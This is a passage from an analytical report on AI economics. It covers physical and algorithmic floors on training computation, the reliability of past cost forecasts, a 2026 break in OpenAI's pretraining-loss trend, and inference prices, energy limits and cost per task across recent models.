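This floor applies only to the H800. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make and does more operations per joule than an H800. If B200s did the same 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations at full speed, the electricity would cost $41,000 and the chips $59,000, for a total of $100,000. At the estimated energy limit for present chip technology, the electricity would cost about $300.

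All these figures hold N fixed, the quantity that has been falling fastest. At Epoch AI's threefold rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 one year later with a third of the operations, and the $100,000 floor would drop to $33,000. A trend forecast that starts from $5.6 million in December 2024 and falls 4.5-fold a year passes $100,000 in the second half of 2027. Nothing physical would stop the cost from going lower, so passing $100,000 is not a reason to reject that forecast.

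Solar panel makers similarly learned to use much less silicon per watt. Engineers can estimate how thin a working silicon wafer could be, but nobody has a comparable figure for how little computation an AI capability needs.

### Candidates for a minimum amount of computation

Information theory gives a minimum amount of computation for training, but it is too low to be useful. Training a model on 14.8 trillion tokens takes at least one operation per token, because each token must be read. DeepSeek's run used about 220 billion times that many. A tighter bound would require a proof that no method of learning could use fewer operations, and mathematicians can rarely prove such things even for simple, well-defined problems.

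Any such bound must also specify what the developer starts with. DeepSeek released the parameters of its model, so anyone can get the same performance by copying a file. There are many cases between copying a model and training one from scratch, such as training a new model on the answers of an old one.

Scaling laws look more promising, because they come from experiments. They describe how a model's loss, the error in its predictions, falls as training computation C grows:

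loss = E + k · C^(−a)

This has the same form as an experience curve with a floor. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study fitted E at 1.69 and a at about 0.15 for ordinary text. Epoch AI refitted the same experiments in 2024 and got 1.82 for E, so even the floor on loss is hard to estimate precisely. E is only a limit on how predictable text is, and it does not determine how much computation a given loss requires. That depends on k and a, and a better training method changes both.

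The third candidate is the human brain. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second would probably be enough to match it, with a central estimate of 10¹⁵. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at the central estimate, matching a brain's first thirty years would take about 10²⁴ operations, a third of what DeepSeek used. At DeepSeek's price per operation, that would cost $1.7 million.

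This figure is useful as a target because it suggests that very general learning is possible with a few million dollars of computation. It isn't a lower limit, since evolution was under no pressure to minimize the computation that learning requires. It may also be too low as a target, because a baby's brain starts with structure that evolution provided. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive estimated that evolution took about 10⁴¹ operations. The two figures are seventeen orders of magnitude apart, and one can argue for almost any number in between.

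### How fast methods improve

Without a floor, a forecaster depends on the trend in algorithmic efficiency, and people who measure it disagree by large factors.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the trend directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training method and a public collection of text, then trained small models on different combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7.

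The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of roughly 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Epoch AI's rate of threefold a year compounds to 729-fold over the same period. If chips had not changed, a performance level that cost $100 million to reach in 2019 would cost $2.3 million in 2025 at the first rate and $137,000 at the second.

Part of the gap must come from scale. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about 330,000 times fewer than DeepSeek-V3. They warn that careful data selection probably matters less for big models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. But they also think new model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, which a test on small models can't detect. Their test also covers only public pretraining methods.

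Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows how much a company's measured gain in training efficiency depends on the scale at which it compares old and new methods. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, which implies a 3.3-fold gain. But if the company runs the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the 2025 methods could match the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵, which implies a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson guesses that rumoured gains of tenfold a year come from the first kind of calculation.

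Davidson's point is about whether AI could speed up its own development, but it also matters for cost forecasts. Someone who wants to reproduce an old level of performance cheaply will use less computation than the original run. If new methods help most in very large runs, a rate measured at the frontier overstates how quickly the old level gets cheaper. The threefold rate may therefore be too fast for forecasting the cost of reproducing a model like DeepSeek-V3 several years later.

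Observed spending is also a poor guide to the minimum cost, because developers don't try to minimise training cost alone. Patel and Han note that leading developers train their models up to 100 times longer than is most economical for training, so that smaller models can do the work and each answer costs less.

### Past forecasts

In 2018 OpenAI's *AI and Compute* reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The last large system on its chart was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from October 2017, at about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. Extending the trend from there to July 2025 gives 2.7 × 10³¹ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶, so the forecast would have been about 55,000 times too high. At DeepSeek's price per operation, the predicted run would have cost $46 trillion, more than the yearly output of the United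 States. A forecaster who compared that cost with any plausible budget would have rejected the extrapolation.

Cotra's 2020 report did include a budget. It assumed that the largest run would cost $1 billion in 2025, that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, and that the operations per dollar would double every two and a half years. It also assumed that every two to three years, better methods would halve the computation needed. The table compares these assumptions with Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 and the two estimates of algorithmic efficiency.

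| Quantity | Cotra, for 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion | $490 million |
| Operations per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Operations in the largest run | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Saving from better methods since 2020 | 3- to 6-fold | 24-fold or 243-fold |

The forecast of the largest run's size was almost exactly right because the first two errors cancelled out. Companies spent half as much as Cotra expected but got two and a half times as much computation for each dollar.

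The forecast of algorithmic efficiency was much worse, even when measured against Patel and Han's slower rate. The cost of a fixed capability depends on algorithmic efficiency as much as on chip prices, so anyone who used the report to predict that cost would have greatly overestimated it. Cotra also capped the total saving from better methods at between 10-fold and 100,000-fold, depending on the scenario. These caps work like the assumed floors in the solar models, and at Epoch AI's rate, progress would have reached the lowest cap in about two years.

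Cottier and co-authors projected that the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If the cost had grown 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4, it would have passed $1 billion in the spring of 2026, so their forecast will probably prove right or slightly conservative.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining record

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The record allows an unusually clean test of trend extrapolation because OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

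Log-perplexity is calculated by taking the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next and averaging the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a recent model that made major advances in mathematics scored about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the right token.

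*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.117 in nine months. A forecaster who extended the old line in February would have expected that drop to take more than five years.

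A scaling law would have done no better. If a is 0.15, even a fivefold increase in computation every year removes only about a fifth of the remaining gap between the loss and E, so the loss should fall by less each year.

How surprising the break is depends on what came before it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it fixed the problem, two years of accumulated research and spare computing capacity took effect all at once. On this view, the fast rate is a temporary catch-up, and the average rate since GPT-4 is a better guide.

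The following table starts from a loss of 0.76 and assumes that this model dates from September 2026. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, so the last column shows the time to reach 0.69.

| Trend used | Fall per year | Loss one year later | Time to reach 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 0.74 | 3.2 years |
| Average since GPT-4 | 0.043 | 0.72 | 1.6 years |
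| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 0.60 | 5 months |

As with DNA sequencing after 2008, the forecast depends almost entirely on which years it is based on. gw's explanation fits the timing well, and a catch-up would not last, so the rate in the bottom row looks too fast for the long run. But Pachocki also thinks AI could help produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, in which case a forecast based on a slower rate would be wrong again.

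Some of the break may come from the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. The sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 4-fold to 10-fold, depending on how one fits the lines. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, which makes it less likely that the break is purely an artefact.

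A more basic limitation for estimating training cost is that the chart plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against the computation used to train them. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs, which raise the cost of the biggest models, and how much came from better methods, which lower the cost of matching older ones.

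Loss also does not capture much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among models with public parameters, capability at a fixed loss still rises about half as fast as it does at the frontier, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent.

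So far, the two broad capability indexes that METR compared with OpenAI's record show no break in 2026. Extending a trend in capability would have given a much better forecast for this year than extending the trend in loss. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so capability could keep rising while the loss barely changed. Such gains make each answer more expensive because the model has to generate more tokens.

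## The cost of running AI models

Developers train a model once but pay for inference, which means running the model, every time someone uses it. The physical floor on inference cost is easy to calculate, but several published trends in that cost disagree by large factors.

### Why output costs more than input

AI companies sell inference by the token, which is a word or part of a word. OpenAI charges one rate for the input tokens a user sends, a lower rate for cached input that the model has recently processed, and a higher rate for the output tokens the model writes.

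A model processes all the tokens of a prompt together. The chip reads a block of parameters from memory and applies it to thousands of tokens before fetching the next block, so the speed of its arithmetic usually limits how fast it processes the prompt. The model generates output one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every new token, the chip has to read all the active parameters again, and it uses each for only two operations, a multiplication and an addition.

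Nvidia's GB300 can perform about 14 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations and read about 8 × 10¹² bytes a second, or about 1,750 operations for each byte it reads. A byte holds two 4-bit parameters, which together need four operations per token. A chip generating text for a single user therefore leaves more than 99 percent of its arithmetic capacity idle.

Providers reduce the waste by batching, or generating a token for each of many users at once, so that a single read of the parameters serves them all. Keeping the arithmetic units busy would take a batch of about 440. Even then, the chip must separately read each conversation's cache, a store of intermediate results.

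### How fast prices have fallen

The published trends differ mainly because they hold different things fixed. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on one of six benchmarks. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score and the benchmark. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI was less sure they would continue.

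The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, according to a published trend line. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and Phi 4, a small Microsoft model with a higher score, cost $0.12 in December 2024. Those two prices imply a fall of about 27-fold a year. The published rate is higher because the trend line starts above GPT-4's actual price, at $53, and ends below Phi 4's, at $0.08.

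A price per token does not reflect changes in the number of tokens a model uses. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It includes only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, and estimates how fast the cost fell at a fixed score. The last column of the table excludes the gain from cheaper hardware, which the paper estimates at 1.43-fold a year.

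| Benchmark | Yearly fall, all models | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 5.3-fold | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Software engineering | 4.7-fold | | |

Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. Gundlach and colleagues therefore attribute the remaining threefold fall to better algorithms, which they define broadly to include better training data. The estimate for software engineering is very uncertain, and its 90 percent range runs from a 32-fold fall to a price increase.

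The threefold figure also depends on which models Gundlach and colleagues included. Across all open-weight models, the cost of running the science benchmark fell only 1.2-fold a year. That is less than the assumed gain from hardware, which would imply no gain from algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues reply that many developers optimise for other goals, such as speed, but the threefold figure still describes progress only among the models that offered the best value.

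These rates are lower than Epoch AI's partly because newer models write much more before answering. The data also start later and include almost ten times as many models per benchmark. As in Epoch AI's analysis, costs fell faster at higher levels of performance. On the science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest.

Over the same period, running whichever model held the record became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. This range is rough because only five to seven models per benchmark set records. If prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, running the new record holder costs ten times as much.

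*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracked list prices without holding performance fixed. Prices halved every 1.10 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced models. For flagship models, an exponential trend explained only 3 percent of the variation in price.

The flagship trend is flat partly because of how Du sorted the models. Du generally counted a model as a flagship if it cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model that became cheap would tend to leave the group. Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, also launched at high prices. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, but DeepSeek soon offered a reasoning model for $0.55. Du takes this as evidence that the high price came from market power, not the cost of reasoning.

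### Prices in late 2026

The next table gives list prices per million tokens. They come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), the newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and a price list that OpenAI published before it released GPT-6.2 in November.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
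| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

The two most expensive models each cost 20 percent less than the previous version. The price of a leading model has fallen by about 30 percent a year since March 2023, when GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens. That decline is far slower than the decline in the price of matching GPT-4, and closer to Du's description of flagship models.

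### A floor for one token

The arithmetic for one token takes at least this much energy:

energy per token = 2 · P · ε

P is the number of active parameters and ε is the energy per operation. A GB300 draws 1,400 watts, so at full speed ε is 1,400 / (14 × 10¹⁵), or 10⁻¹³ joules. The leading companies don't publish the size of their models, so this estimate assumes a model with 10¹² active parameters. Each token then needs 0.2 joules. A million tokens need 0.056 kilowatt-hours, which cost 0.44 cents at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

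Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 picojoules, or 40 per byte. At 4 bits each, the parameters fill 500 gigabytes, and reading them once takes 20 joules, a hundred times as much as the arithmetic. Sharing the read among 100 users reduces it to 0.2 joules per token. If each user's cache holds 10 gigabytes, which is plausible for a long conversation, reading it adds 0.4 joules per token, and that read can't be shared.

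The chips cost much more than this electricity. Eight GB300s can hold the parameters and the 100 caches, which total 1,500 gigabytes, and can read all of this data 43 times a second. Each user therefore gets 43 tokens a second, and each chip produces 533. The arithmetic units run at only 8 percent of their maximum speed.

The lower rows of the next table use an assumed cost of $3 an hour and an assumed power draw of 2.5 kilowatts for a chip and its share of the data centre. *Position* (2026), a paper on the energy use of inference, puts utilisation at 30 to 70 percent after losses from scheduling and uneven demand, so the last row uses an assumed 50 percent.

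| Costs included | Cost per million output tokens | $40 price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity for arithmetic | $0.0044 | 9,000 |
| Electricity for arithmetic and memory reads | $0.018 | 2,250 |
| All electricity in the data centre | $0.10 | 384 |
| Chips, building and electricity, always busy | $1.56 | 26 |
| The same, busy half the time | $3.13 | 13 |

The first two rows are design-specific floors for this chip and this size of model. The last two are bottom-up estimates. They are probably optimistic, because chips rarely reach their full memory speed and because many large models use different parameters for different tokens, so a batch has to read more than any one token's active parameters.

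The remaining factor of 13 covers training, research, staff and free users as well as profit. It would change in proportion if the model were larger or smaller than assumed.

Input costs less to process than output. At 60 percent of its full arithmetic speed, a chip processes 4,200 input tokens a second, at a cost of 20 cents per million. That is about an eighth of the cost of output on a chip that is always busy, while the list price of input is a fifth of the list price of output.

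Anthropic also sells a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. On the eight chips in this example, that speed would require cutting the batch from 100 users to 10, which would quadruple the cost per token. If real costs are similar, Anthropic either accepts a lower margin on fast mode or has a cheaper way to reach that speed.

### How long the trends could continue

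If the cost of serving this model stayed fixed, each trend would reach it after the following number of years, starting from $40.

| Trend | Fall per year | Years to $3.13, full cost | Years to $0.10, all electricity | Years to $0.0044, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, fastest | 900-fold | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4 on science | 40-fold | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, slowest | 9-fold | 1.2 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
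| Gundlach and colleagues, upper | 10-fold | 1.1 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lower | 5-fold | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| Du, cheap models | 1.9-fold | 4.0 | 9.4 | 14 |
| Du, mid-priced models | 1.6-fold | 5.7 | 13 | 20 |

The fixed-performance trends follow a level of performance, not a particular model. When a smaller model reaches the same score, P falls and the floor falls with it, so the arithmetic does not set a hard limit that must end all of these trends within six years.

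In Epoch AI's data, GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021. By September 2024, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored higher on a test of general knowledge and cost 8 cents per million tokens. The price fell 750-fold, but the arithmetic per token also fell 58-fold, so the ratio of the price to its floor fell only 13-fold.

With a moving floor, the time until the price meets it is:

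years = ln(G) / (ln r − ln f)

G is the current gap between price and floor, r is the factor by which the price falls each year, and f is the factor by which the floor falls each year. In the GPT-3 example, r was about 10.2 and f was 4.2. At those rates, a 9,000-fold gap would take ten years to close, compared with four if the floor stayed constant. If f were as large as r, the price would never reach the floor. More efficient chips would lower the floor further.

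Models can't shrink forever without losing capability. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain writes that there is probably a size below which no model can be a strong general agent. Nobody has a good estimate of that size, so it can't yet be used to set a floor on cost.

### Energy as a limit on output

Electricity accounts for only 20 cents of the $3 chip-hour, but a data centre can't always buy more of it. *Position* represents this with a formula that has two ceilings:

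tokens per second = min(K / c, W / e) · U

K is the number of operations the chips can actually perform each second, and c is the number needed per token. W is the power that reaches the computing equipment, and e is the energy per token. U is the share of this capacity that the operator uses. All of these apply to a fixed quality and speed of service, because a worse model could produce more tokens.

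For models with about 65 billion parameters on H100 chips, *Position* collects these figures for e:

| Method | Joules per token |
|---|---|
| 16-bit parameters, batch of 8 | 3.5 |
| 4-bit parameters, batch of 8 | 1.2 |
| Compressed cache, batch of 24 | 1.1 |
| Compressed cache and 4-bit parameters (projected) | 0.35 |

The measurements come from different systems, so the comparison between rows is rough. At an H100's best 16-bit efficiency, the arithmetic for such a model takes about 0.09 joules per token. The energy measured in the first row is 38 times that. Reading the parameters takes roughly another 0.65 joules, and much of the rest probably goes to chips that draw power while they wait for data.

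Suppose a data centre has a 100-megawatt grid connection and uses half its capacity. The average data centre draws 1.56 watts for each watt that reaches its computers, so at 3.5 joules per token it could produce 9.2 million tokens a second. One of the best sites draws 1.09 watts, and at 1.1 joules per token it could produce 42 million. Both would have the same electricity bill, but the second could sell 4.6 times as many tokens, provided it has enough chips. Where power is scarce, saving energy is therefore worth far more than the reduction in the bill.

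### Cost per task

Buyers usually want finished work rather than tokens. The cost of a successful result is the cost of one attempt, including any time spent checking it, divided by the share of attempts that succeed. The next table compares two hypothetical models on the same task, one at Fable 5.2's prices and the other at Luna's. The cheaper model needs five times as many tokens, and checking each attempt takes $10 worth of someone's time.

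| | Expensive model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 2 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
| New input | 100,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens |
| Output | 50,000 tokens | 250,000 tokens |
| Cost per attempt | $3.20 | $0.28 |
| Success rate | 50% | 5% |
| Cost per success, no checking | $6.40 | $5.50 |
| Cost per success, with checking | $26 | $206 |

The cheaper model's output tokens cost one-eightieth as much as the expensive model's, but each successful result costs nearly the same. If someone has to check every attempt, the cheaper model costs far more per success.

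Price per token and cost per task can also move in opposite directions. Denain describes two models that solved about 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 used 5 million. The total cost fell only about threefold, so the price per token must have roughly tripled.

### Whether the burden lasts

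Toby Ord thinks AI progress increasingly depends on spending more each time a model runs. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he argues that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to make good use of much longer chains of thought. In one early example, the chains were about 30 times longer. A developer can spread the cost of training over more users, but it has to pay for long chains of thought on every use.

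Ord's main evidence is two charts that OpenAI published for o1. Using 100 times as much inference raised the model's score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from 33 to 66 percent, about half as steep a rise on a logarithmic scale. Matching the gain from inference would therefore take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the training bill. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5.

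Denain accepts much of this but disputes that the burden will last. The cost of a fixed capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, as smaller models learn from larger ones, serving software improves and models reason more concisely. A task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years at the faster rate, or $2,000 at the slower one.

Ord also considers the evidence on reinforcement learning thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and one study found that a better training method more than doubled the slope. He did check the pattern against later models. Going from o1 to o3 took about ten times as much reinforcement learning and helped about as much as tripling the number of tokens. The 10,000-fold figure therefore describes those models reasonably well but is a weak basis for forecasting newer ones.

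The cost trends are easier to reconcile. Suppose the newest model costs three times as much to use each year, and the cost of any fixed capability then falls by a factor of five each year. A model released a year from now would take about eight months after its release to fall to the launch cost of today's newest model, and one released in two years would take sixteen. Someone with a fixed budget would get a year's worth of frontier progress every 20 months, about 60 percent of the speed at the frontier. The full ranges from Gundlach and colleagues give between 36 and 68 percent.

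Direct measurements give a similar result for one benchmark, the science questions, where scores improved about half as fast at a fixed cost as they did without a cost limit. The limit made much less difference in mathematics and software engineering. Denain is therefore right that each capability soon becomes cheap, but buyers on a fixed budget can still fall further behind the frontier in at least some fields, as Ord argues.

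Ord's evidence on the cost of whole tasks is weaker. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* used a chart from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The implied cost of replacing an hour of human work ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 at its most economical to $350 for o3 at its limit, compared with $120 for a software engineer. METR had only estimated the prices of some OpenAI models, based on the price of o1, which was more expensive.

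The method also overstates costs. It divides the budget allowed per task by the length of task that a model completes half the time, but the budget has to be large enough for much longer tasks. In METR's data, successful runs near that length cost about 3 percent of what a human would charge, with no upward trend across models. Counting only successful runs may understate costs, but probably not by enough to hide a steep rise. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord later called the result "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

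Prices since then fit Denain's view somewhat better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, and Astra's price per token fell too.

### Cost per user

A user's bill is the cost per task multiplied by the number of tasks, so it can rise even as tokens and tasks get cheaper. According to *Position*, China used about 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, roughly 1,000 times as many as in early 2024. That is about 100,000 tokens a day for each person in the country. If prices fell tenfold a year over those two years, about 100-fold in total, the overall bill still rose about tenfold.

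Subscriptions hide this from most users. Anthropic's plans cost $20 a month, or $100 to $200 for heavier use. At list prices, $20 would pay for only six attempts at the task in the example above. A plan that allows many more depends on other subscribers using less, or on the provider's own costs being far below its list prices.

Ord expects access to become less equal as inference grows. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he pointed to an OpenAI subscription that cost ten times as much as the ordinary one. His expectation is compatible with a forecast that a fixed capability will get cheaper, because people who want the best available model may still pay more every year.
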